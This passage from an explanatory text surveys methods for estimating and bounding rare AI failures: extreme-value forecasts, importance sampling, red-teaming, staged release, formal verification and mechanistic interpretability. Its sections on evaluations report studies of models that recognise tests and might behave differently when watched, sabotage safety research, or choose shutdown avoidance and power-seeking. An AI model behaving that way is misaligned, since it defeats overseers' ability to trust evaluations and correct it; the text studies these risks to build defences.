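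Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. It is roughly what we should expect from the worst of n prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution takes one of only three shapes. If the scores follow the shape called Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. At the score that one prompt in n reaches, this share is 1/n, so

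−ln n = aψ + b, and therefore ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of n.

Every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts will elicit the behaviour about once in 60 tries. A tester who saw only one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures.

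Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by far more. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

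In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, because that is quick to calculate. In a smaller experiment with actual replies, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would work more often than not. They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions that adapt a model to a job, such as sales, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The paper acknowledges that a model's choices in a quiz may differ from its conduct in a real job.

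Many small probabilities can also add up, even when no prompt stands out. If a million prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad reply, sending each one once will produce about ten bad replies.

These forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that the ten highest-scoring test prompts already lie on the line that the far tail follows. The second assumption can fail undetected. If one phrase in a billion makes a model misbehave and similar phrases have no effect, the ten highest scores will give no indication of it. Jones and colleagues think their method could be extended to billions of requests, which would take only a slightly longer line on their graph, but checking the line that far out would require sending those billions of requests.

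### Making rare replies common

Measuring a small elicitation probability takes many samples. If a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 10,000 tries, 500 tries will produce no harmful reply about 95% of the time. *Importance sampling* avoids the need for so many samples by drawing them from a second model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models' probabilities.

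Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives reply x, and q(x) the probability that the second model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. We sample replies from the second model and average

h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

The second model gives reply x with probability q(x). This cancels the q(x) in the denominator, so the estimate equals, on average, the original model's probability of a harmful reply. This is the same kind of correction as reweighting test emails to match a new user's mail, but applied to replies instead of inputs.

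Suppose the second model gives a harmful reply half the time, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as common as in the original. Out of 500 samples, about 250 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000, so together they count as 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which is the original model's correct rate of harmful replies. In 500 samples of its own, the original model would probably have given no harmful replies.

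In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the second model by shifting the original's internal activity towards harmful replies. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The correction works only if the second model can give every harmful reply that the original can. The estimate omits any kind of harmful reply that the second model never gives, however many samples we take. Angell and colleagues formally meet this condition by mixing in some of the original model's probabilities. Replies that the second model gives very rarely still cause problems in practice, because a small sample will usually miss them and will occasionally include one with an enormous weight.

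They also found that checking a single reply to each request can miss harmful behaviour. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

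Another approach is to reach a rare event in stages. Suppose we want to know how often a model gives extremely long answers. We send it a batch of random prompts and keep the tenth that produce the longest answers. We then generate variations on those prompts, keep the top tenth again, and repeat. If the answers reach the extreme length after four rounds, the probability is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, although we never had to find anything rarer than one in ten. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to estimate how often models give overlong or endlessly repetitive answers. The method uses only the model's replies and needed as few as 200 evaluations.

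Estimating the probability of a rare behaviour in stages requires intermediate behaviours that lead towards it. Response length meets this requirement, because a long answer is a step towards a very long one. There may be no such steps between perfect honesty and plotting a fraud. The estimated probability also applies only to the distribution the prompts came from. Eshra and colleagues build their distribution from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, and they say that their figures are not estimates of how often people will see the behaviour.

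Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea within a single reply. They sample from the original model, but use its internal activity to repeatedly shift effort towards half-written replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The choice between such methods isn't settled, since *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that their ranking depends on how one penalises errors. ARC hopes to deduce such probabilities from a network's structure, without any sampling.

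### Looking for failures on purpose

Testers can try to make a model fail instead of estimating how often it fails. People do this by hand, which developers call red-teaming, and programs do it by repeatedly adjusting a prompt to elicit a forbidden reply. Finding a failure proves that the flaw exists and requires no assumption about distributions.

Searching for prompts that make a model fail doesn't show how common the failure is. The search favours prompts that cause trouble, so the share of its prompts that trigger the failure doesn't indicate what share of ordinary prompts would. As Jones and colleagues point out, a search may find a failure too rare ever to occur in use. It may also miss a common one by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck.

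A search that finds no failures is therefore evidence only about the failures it could have found. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether four models would sabotage research on AI safety (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The models were GPT-5 and three Claude models from Anthropic, one of them not yet released. Each worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, with opportunities to do its task badly on purpose. An automated judge flagged some of the sessions, but people who read a sample of these found only false alarms. The search found no sabotage, although two of the models often openly refused to help.

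Souly and colleagues say they might have missed a model that would commit sabotage only when it was very confident of not being caught, or that was waiting for some other trigger. They also tried only a limited set of scenarios. Their result is some evidence against a ready willingness to commit sabotage, but it isn't an estimate of how often sabotage would occur.

Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. Because the conversations were a random sample, the researchers could calculate an upper limit on how common an undetected kind could be. They assumed that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten kinds to find. A kind expected to appear 20 times in a sample of this size has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even with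 ten such kinds, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. Since 20 in 700,000 is one in 35,000, the researchers can be 95% confident that no new kind is more common than that.

For a failure that testers already know how to recognise, the 3/n rule would give a limit of about one in 233,000 from the same conversations. The limit is nearly seven times weaker when testers don't know what to look for. Little evidence so far supports the assumption about the audit, because the audit's one known success was finding calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour.

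### Tests that models can recognise

Like invented training scenarios, tests can share a feature that distinguishes them from real use. Moving from testing to deployment is then a distribution shift, even when the tasks are the same. A model could behave differently in deployment, in which case good test results would be evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify sessions as one or the other, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the sessions in each group of standard evaluations as tests. It also labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

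A model that can tell when asked whether it is being tested might never consider the question otherwise, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model mentioned being under evaluation in 26.8% of sessions from a set of tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. In the scheming tests, an automated monitor judged that these thoughts often influenced the model's behaviour.

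A model may detect that it is in a test without writing this down. The absence of such statements is therefore weak evidence that the model has not detected the test, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes about its own use of this measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using only the network's internal activity.

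*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on a more varied set of transcripts. Given one test and one real session, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model was the best at distinguishing tests from real sessions.

Their results also qualify the case for replay. The models' judgements depended partly on which model had written the conversation. For instance, every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Replacing the last reply, or the last nine messages, didn't remove this effect. In a replay before release, the new model continues a conversation that an older model helped to write, so signs of the older model remain in it. The 5.12% figure doesn't show whether that matters, because it comes from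 GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations.

Better simulation can remove some of the signs that a model is being tested. Souly and colleagues reran everyday coding tasks from their own institute's records in a simulated setting. Asked which of two sessions was the test, most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models still identified sabotage scenarios as tests, even in the same setting, because of the tasks themselves. AI systems are rarely in a position to sabotage safety research, so a well-informed model has good reason to doubt that such a situation is real. Replaying real sessions can't solve this, since few of that kind exist. Realistic tests are therefore hardest to build for the rare, serious situations in which a failure would do the most damage.

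### Learning from early use

Real use has no such signs to remove. In a *staged release*, developers offer a model to a few users first, watch for failures, and widen access if they find none. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts during such a release. As requests arrive, developers can track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how much longer use can continue at low risk. The forecast then depends less on old data, because each day's requests provide a new sample.

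Suppose early users send 300,000 requests and nobody sees a failure. By the 3/n rule, the next 30 million requests could still bring up to about 300 failures, even if they resemble the first 300,000. That would be tolerable if each failure were an out-of-place mention of goblins, but not if each were a deleted company database.

Developers can learn about a flaw from use only after it has caused at least one failure. It causes exactly one if somebody notices the first failure at once and can withdraw the model. If people notice only one failure in ten, the first one they notice is, on average, the tenth. Learning this way is acceptable when each failure does little damage, somebody is likely to notice it, and the developers can undo it. It is too dangerous when a single failure could kill many people or leave the developers unable to withdraw the model, because then no first stage of deployment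 is small enough.

Staged release also assumes that later use will resemble the early stages. A cautious developer makes this less likely by starting with trusted customers and small tasks. Attackers come later, and behaviour that depends on high stakes will not appear until access is wide. If a company lets an agent sort its email for a year without trouble and then puts it in charge of payments, that year has not tested how the agent handles payments.

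## Proofs that cover every input in a stated set

Replays, forecasts and staged releases all depend on later inputs resembling earlier ones. A proof doesn't need that assumption. If we can calculate what a network does on every input in a set, the result holds for any input in that set, even if an attacker chooses it. The hard parts are defining a set that includes the inputs we worry about, choosing a property worth proving, and finishing the calculation.

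### Calculating with ranges

Take a tiny network that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose x can be any number between 0 and 2. We can't test them all, but we can replace each number in the calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. This method is *interval bound propagation*.

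| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| x | 0 to 2 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 to 2 |
| x − 1 | −1 to 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 to 1 |
| y | −1 to 2 |

The lower bound on y is the smallest first term minus the largest second term, 0 − 1 = −1, and the upper bound is the largest first term minus the smallest second term, 2 − 0 = 2. The actual range of y is narrower, from 0 to 1. When x is at most 1, the second term is 0, so y equals x. When x is greater than 1, y is x − (x − 1) = 1.

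The range is wider than necessary because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x. For y to be −1, x would have to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second. The range is still *sound*, meaning that it includes every value y can take. It therefore proves that y never exceeds 3, but it doesn't show whether y ever exceeds 1.5.

In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and loses more of the relationships between the values. Suppose one layer turns a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next does the same to the results. The outputs are 2a and 2b, so if a and b start between −1 and 1, the outputs lie between −2 and 2. Calculating each layer's ranges from the previous layer's ranges alone gives −4 to 4, which is twice as wide as the true range. Every further pair of such layers doubles this factor, so after 20 layers the calculated ranges are 1,024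 times as wide as the true ones.

One remedy is to keep track of what the terms share. A *zonotope* does this by writing every quantity in terms of the same unknowns, each between −1 and 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes as a well-established tool for this purpose. We can write x as 1 + e. The first term is then also 1 + e, because x is never negative. The second term, ReLU(e), always lies within 0.25 of the line 0.5e + 0.25, so it equals 0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25f, where f is a new unknown that stands for the error. Subtracting gives y = 0.75 + 0.5e − 0.25f, which lies between 0 and 1.5. Part of e cancels, which removes three quarters of the slack.

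Developers can also train a network so that its interval bounds are tight. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, note that these bounds can be weak for networks in general. But when they trained networks to lower the worst loss the intervals allowed, the networks adapted until the bounds were tight.

### Exact verification and its cost

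We can get the exact range of y by considering two cases, x below 1 and x above 1. In each case we know whether x − 1 is negative, so the network reduces to a straight line. But every ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs avoid most of these cases by calculating bounds first and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the leading tools therefore usually rely on sound bounds, even though these sometimes fail to give an answer.

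An annual competition measures these tools' progress. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows how many problems the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled by proving the property or finding an input that violates it.

| Networks | Parameters | Set of inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
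| Safety checks for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A photograph with every value changed by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | A photograph with limited changes to one pixel, many or all | 18 of 18 |

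The first row comes closest to what the insect classifier's owner wants. The networks in that row have two to six inputs, and a proof covers every state the controller is meant to handle, familiar or not. Premise 4 no longer matters for such a system as long as the state stays within the limits.

The last row shows that a proof can cover a large network if the set of inputs is small. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they involve more kinds of nonlinear step. Those in the competition have only two or three layers, and the language model Gopher is about 3.7 million times as large as the biggest of them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers of that problem set had removed most cases with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may not reveal which tools give false proofs. ACT also received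 ten penalties on other problem sets.

Verifying a network remains difficult even when it has been trained to make verification easier. Konstantin Kaulen trained one set of image classifiers for this purpose. On CIFAR-10, one network classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and the tool α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct however each colour value changed by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were only 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds per picture, the tool left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided.

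A proof can also be wrong if the program that produced it is flawed. In the main part of the competition, eight of the tools received penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and the winner received one penalty. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but real networks run on rounded numbers, so an answer very close to the boundary can change from one computer to another. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

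One set of problems in the competition tests distribution shift. Its designers joined a classifier of handwritten digits to a second network that slants the digits, and asked whether the classifier stays correct for every slant within some range. Several tools settled all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. So we can prove that a model stays correct under a shift if somebody can describe the shift mathematically. Here the description is a trained network, so each proof covers only the slanted digits that the second network can produce.

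### Randomised smoothing

Another method works for classifiers of any size because it uses only their outputs. As *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes, we make many copies of a photograph, add random noise to each, classify them all and take the majority answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the *smoothed* classifier.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the majority answer stays the same for every change to the photograph smaller than

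R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. We measure the size of a change by squaring the change in each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

The formula works because moving the photograph moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the shares of the labels can't change much. In the worst case, a move of size r lowers the leading label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These two shares are equal when r equals R.

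Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, and R is 0.64. We have to estimate p_A and p_B from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. But we generate the noise ourselves, so its distribution can't shift after the test.

A radius of 0.64 is very small. A photograph for VGG-16 has 150,528 colour values, so a change spread evenly across them can move each one by only 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual scale of 255. If replacing the leaves behind a beetle with a kitchen table changed 100,000 values by 0.3 each, the new photograph would be about 95 away from the old one, roughly 150 times the radius.

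So the guarantee covers slightly altered versions of a known photograph, which helps against an attacker who makes changes too small to see. It doesn't cover the new combinations of features that separate the four insect rules. It also shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. A leaf detector could have as large a radius as an insect detector around a photograph of a beetle on a leaf.

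The 2019 paper also proves that we can't guarantee any larger set that contains this ball without knowing more than the label probabilities. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, but these regions also surround a known input.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

A proof can use knowledge of how a network works to cover inputs far from any known example without trying them all. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on very small transformers with one layer and one attention head, the part that sets how much weight each item in the input gets. Each network received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies with different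 random seeds, and on average the copies were right for 99.92% of inputs.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. Checking every input is the longest proof, and it gives the exact accuracy. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the model works. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

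The first shortcut uses the network's structure to greatly reduce the number of cases to check. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, each with the same largest and last numbers and at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs made from those numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of the network's mechanism, for instance by grouping all numbers well below the largest one and assuming the worst about them.

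| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify how attention is calculated | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. After that, the bound falls quickly. The accuracy in the fourth row is half that in the third because the method in the fourth row adds the worst values of two terms that share a variable, although no single value of the variable makes both terms that bad. Intervals gave −1 to 2 for y for the same reason.

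Gross and colleagues measured understanding by how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the explanation. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, those that left fewer numbers unexplained tended to be shorter. The bounds also depended on the explanation's accuracy. Some short proofs treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each input number, and they gave better bounds for networks in which this was closer to true. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by the proof it supports, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose.

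The explanations always left out small effects that looked like noise. When the researchers simplified each matrix behind the attention pattern separately and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up.

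ARC, which funded the work, draws a stronger conclusion in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks, because a proof must account for every way the parts could interact, and it is hard to prove that the parts have no hidden pattern. For example, nobody has proved even that each digit appears equally often in π, although everyone expects it. ARC therefore works on estimates that are not proven but could apply to larger networks. The max-of-four networks are weak evidence about what can be proved for larger ones, but leftover errors were already a problem with a single layer.

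Later work covers real language models, but with much smaller sets of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and turns each token into a list of numbers. Its method is meant to show that the model's next token stays the same when these numbers change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it succeeded on 40% of 50 samples. The method multiplies its estimate of the error by a safety factor of 2, chosen because a factor of 1.5, which gave 54%, had produced some false certificates. The result is therefore not strictly a proof. Users can also enter only whole tokens, so a range this small mostly contains inputs that nobody can enter.

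Sets of actual prompts are harder to cover because they contain far too many prompts to try one by one. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), the set therefore needs a structure that a proof can use, such as a fixed grammar.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The properties discussed so far concern a network's outputs, but people care about the effects of those outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving properties of the effects, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

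Suppose a large neural network chooses the speed of a self-driving car. The specification requires that the car can always stop before the nearest obstacle. In the world model, the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking, so the verifier allows this speed only if the road is clear for at least 50 metres. Otherwise, a simple backup system takes over.

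The verifier checks each decision before the car acts on it, so nobody needs to predict how the network will behave on strange inputs. This avoids the limits on network size, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the network doesn't have to be interpretable. Their own examples include an AI system that translates programs between programming languages, with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one, and machines for making DNA that provably can't produce certain pathogens.

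Even for ordinary software, such proofs take a great deal of expert work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to do most of it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a checker can be just a few hundred lines of code, so people would need to trust only the checker. Progress since then gives some support to this expectation. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, is a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University built in about two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It received no penalties in the main part of the competition, though that doesn't prove it works correctly.

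A more basic objection is that nobody can write "harm" as a formula. No known formula can even determine from pixel colours whether a picture contains an insect, which is why proofs about image classifiers usually start from an already labelled photograph. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who receives it and on much else that the prompt leaves out, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may match our judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

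Dalrymple and colleagues accept these difficulties and offer several replies. A specification can be narrow, as with the DNA machine. It can be stricter than necessary, ruling out some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. It can also apply to a whole system instead of its parts. For example, we can define a collision between cars without defining what a pedestrian looks like in a picture. They add that AI could help suggest and criticise specifications, and that most other approaches to safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do.

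These replies are convincing for cars and DNA machines, but much less so for a general assistant. One suggestion is to let neural networks represent concepts that people can't define. The proof would then depend on how those networks classify unfamiliar situations, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. The car has a milder version of this problem, because something has to detect the obstacle before the verifier can measure the distance to it.

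The world model may also be wrong. On ice, the car might slow by only 2 metres per second every second and need 110 metres to stop. The proof would remain valid, but the car would crash. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. It could allow for any braking rate from 2 to 5, and the verifier would then require 110 metres in all weather. They suggest treating human behaviour in the same way, as a set of possible actions for which the specification must always hold. Allowing for more possibilities makes the proof more trustworthy but also rules out more actions that would be useful. For example, a car that allows for everything a pedestrian might do may never move.

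They also show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone still has to justify the value of ε. If the evidence comes from how well the model has predicted familiar situations, the justification again assumes that new situations will resemble old ones.

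Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. This is an advantage, as it was in the boiler calculation. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires a world predictable enough to model. But a system may be able to predict people well without giving anyone a model they can read and check. They acknowledge that there may be a trade-off between how accurate a model of human behaviour is and how well people can understand it.

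## Predicting behaviour from an explanation of the mechanism

The engineer estimated the boiler's limit at about 50 bar from an explanation of why its wall held at 10 bar. If we knew why a neural network does well in training, we might likewise be able to predict which new inputs would make it fail. For instance, if we found that the insect classifier gets its training photographs right by detecting leaves, we could predict that it will miss the beetle on the kitchen table.

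*Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that looks for such explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines it as producing explanations of networks that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. To be falsifiable, an explanation has to imply predictions that could turn out wrong.

### An explanation that worked and one that fell short

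The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One of them, with ten parameters, reads two numbers, a and then b, and has to pick the smaller. When the numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

Researchers worked out from the parameters how it does this. The idea is easiest to see in a perfect version they built by hand, which has two internal units. After it has read both numbers, one unit contains b − a and the other contains a − b, with any negative value replaced by 0. Whichever unit isn't zero shows which number is smaller. The trained network does nearly the same, but it gives the two numbers slightly unequal weights. When a and b are close together, the weights differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only if the numbers differ by less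 than about 0.05%.

This is enough to calculate the error rate. If we plot each pair as a point on a plane, the pairs that the network gets wrong fill two thin wedges along the line where a equals b, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. The inputs are equally common in every direction, so the error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle, which is 2/4,096 divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as well by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of test runs.

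The explanation also applies to numbers much larger than any in training. The network has no constant terms, so multiplying both inputs by a million multiplies everything inside it by a million and doesn't change its choice. We can therefore predict that it will choose correctly between 2,000,000 and 3,000,000, but might fail on 3,000,000 and 3,000,500. We could not have made either prediction from a held-out test drawn from the training distribution.

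A larger network in the collection has 432 parameters and 16 internal units. It reads ten numbers and finds the position of the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. Five of its units seem to have clear roles. One contains roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another contains the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. After the network reads 2 and then 7, these units contain about 2 and 5. The other three also track the largest number so far, but two of them leave out one of the recent numbers.

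A network could solve the task by leaving out each of the ten numbers in turn and calculating the maximum of the rest. This maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, in which case it falls to the second-largest. A hand-built network that calculates all ten maxima with 22 units was right 99% of the time.

But this explained only part of the trained network. Most of its other 11 units have much denser connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of its units to those of the hand-built network. They also had no way to account for the errors in their approximations, which were larger for the more complicated units. The trained network fails nearly five times as often as the hand-built one, and nobody could work out its failure rate from the explanation.

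Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that trained networks will often behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb rather than one tidy program. If so, finding a neat mechanism in five units is weak evidence about what the other 11 do.

### Measuring how complete an explanation is

An incomplete explanation can sound as convincing as a complete one, so researchers need a way to measure how complete an explanation is. One way, used with the max-of-four networks, is to grade an explanation by the proof it supports.

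ARC's alternative, *surprise accounting*, counts the coincidences that remain in an explanation. A result that had a one in 2ᵏ chance counts as k bits of surprise. To explain the ten-parameter network, the researchers checked 14 yes/no facts about its parameters and made 4 comparisons, which adds up to 18 bits. They also found two pairs of weights that were equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which adds 22 bits. Given these facts, which total 40 bits, the network's accuracy is no longer surprising.

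ARC considers an explanation complete if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection in training, with both measured in bits. It thinks a surprise of 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make those weights nearly equal. Checking a much deeper network case by case would not meet it, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the network.

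### The rule for a mechanistic estimate

People can't study a network with a trillion parameters unit by unit. ARC therefore wants one program to find the explanation and another to use it to calculate, for example, the probability that the model will do something catastrophic. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such a number a *mechanistic estimate* if the program deduces it from the network's structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the rule that we should never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour we have seen. The rule applies to the network's parts as well as its outputs. If two units were active together on 100 inputs, we can't assume they will be active together on other inputs.

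The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how strict this rule is. Suppose a function takes n yes/no inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. We run it on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and it returns 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. The mechanistic estimate is only 100/2ⁿ (about 0.0001 for n = 20), because we know the output for 100 inputs and have no reason to change our estimate for the rest.

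If the function always returns 1, that estimate is terrible, but there should be a reason why it always returns 1. For example, the function might check whether the first input is either yes or no, which is always true. Given this explanation, the estimator can return 1 for all 2²⁰ inputs, including any that the training distribution leaves out.

The rule allows random checks as long as we don't generalise from them. It also allows unproven assumptions. For example, we might assume that half of all numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, and that knowing whether one number does is no help in predicting whether another does. Checking 1,000 of these numbers at random would then change the estimate for those 1,000 only. Mathematicians haven't proved this independence, so the result is an estimate and not a proof. If the assumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be a reason that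 could be added to the explanation.

### Estimating an event too rare to sample

Suppose an AI agent would destroy a company's records only if it had administrator rights, the backups had failed and it misread an instruction. If each of these three conditions has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and we know from an explanation of the model and its inputs that they are independent, we can multiply the probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. We would need about 10¹⁸ runs on random inputs to estimate this probability directly. If the explanation doesn't give us the three individual probabilities, we can measure them separately with about 3 million runs in total.

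The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent, so the explanation has to be right about how they are connected. Suppose it left out a fault, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, that causes all three at once. The catastrophe would then be about a hundred million times more likely than the estimate, and a test of a few million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake.

We can recalculate the estimate for circumstances that have never occurred. If the company gives every agent administrator rights, the first probability rises to 1 and the estimate rises to 10⁻¹². Sampling under the old arrangement would have shown no failures and would not have revealed that this change matters.

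### The matching sampling principle

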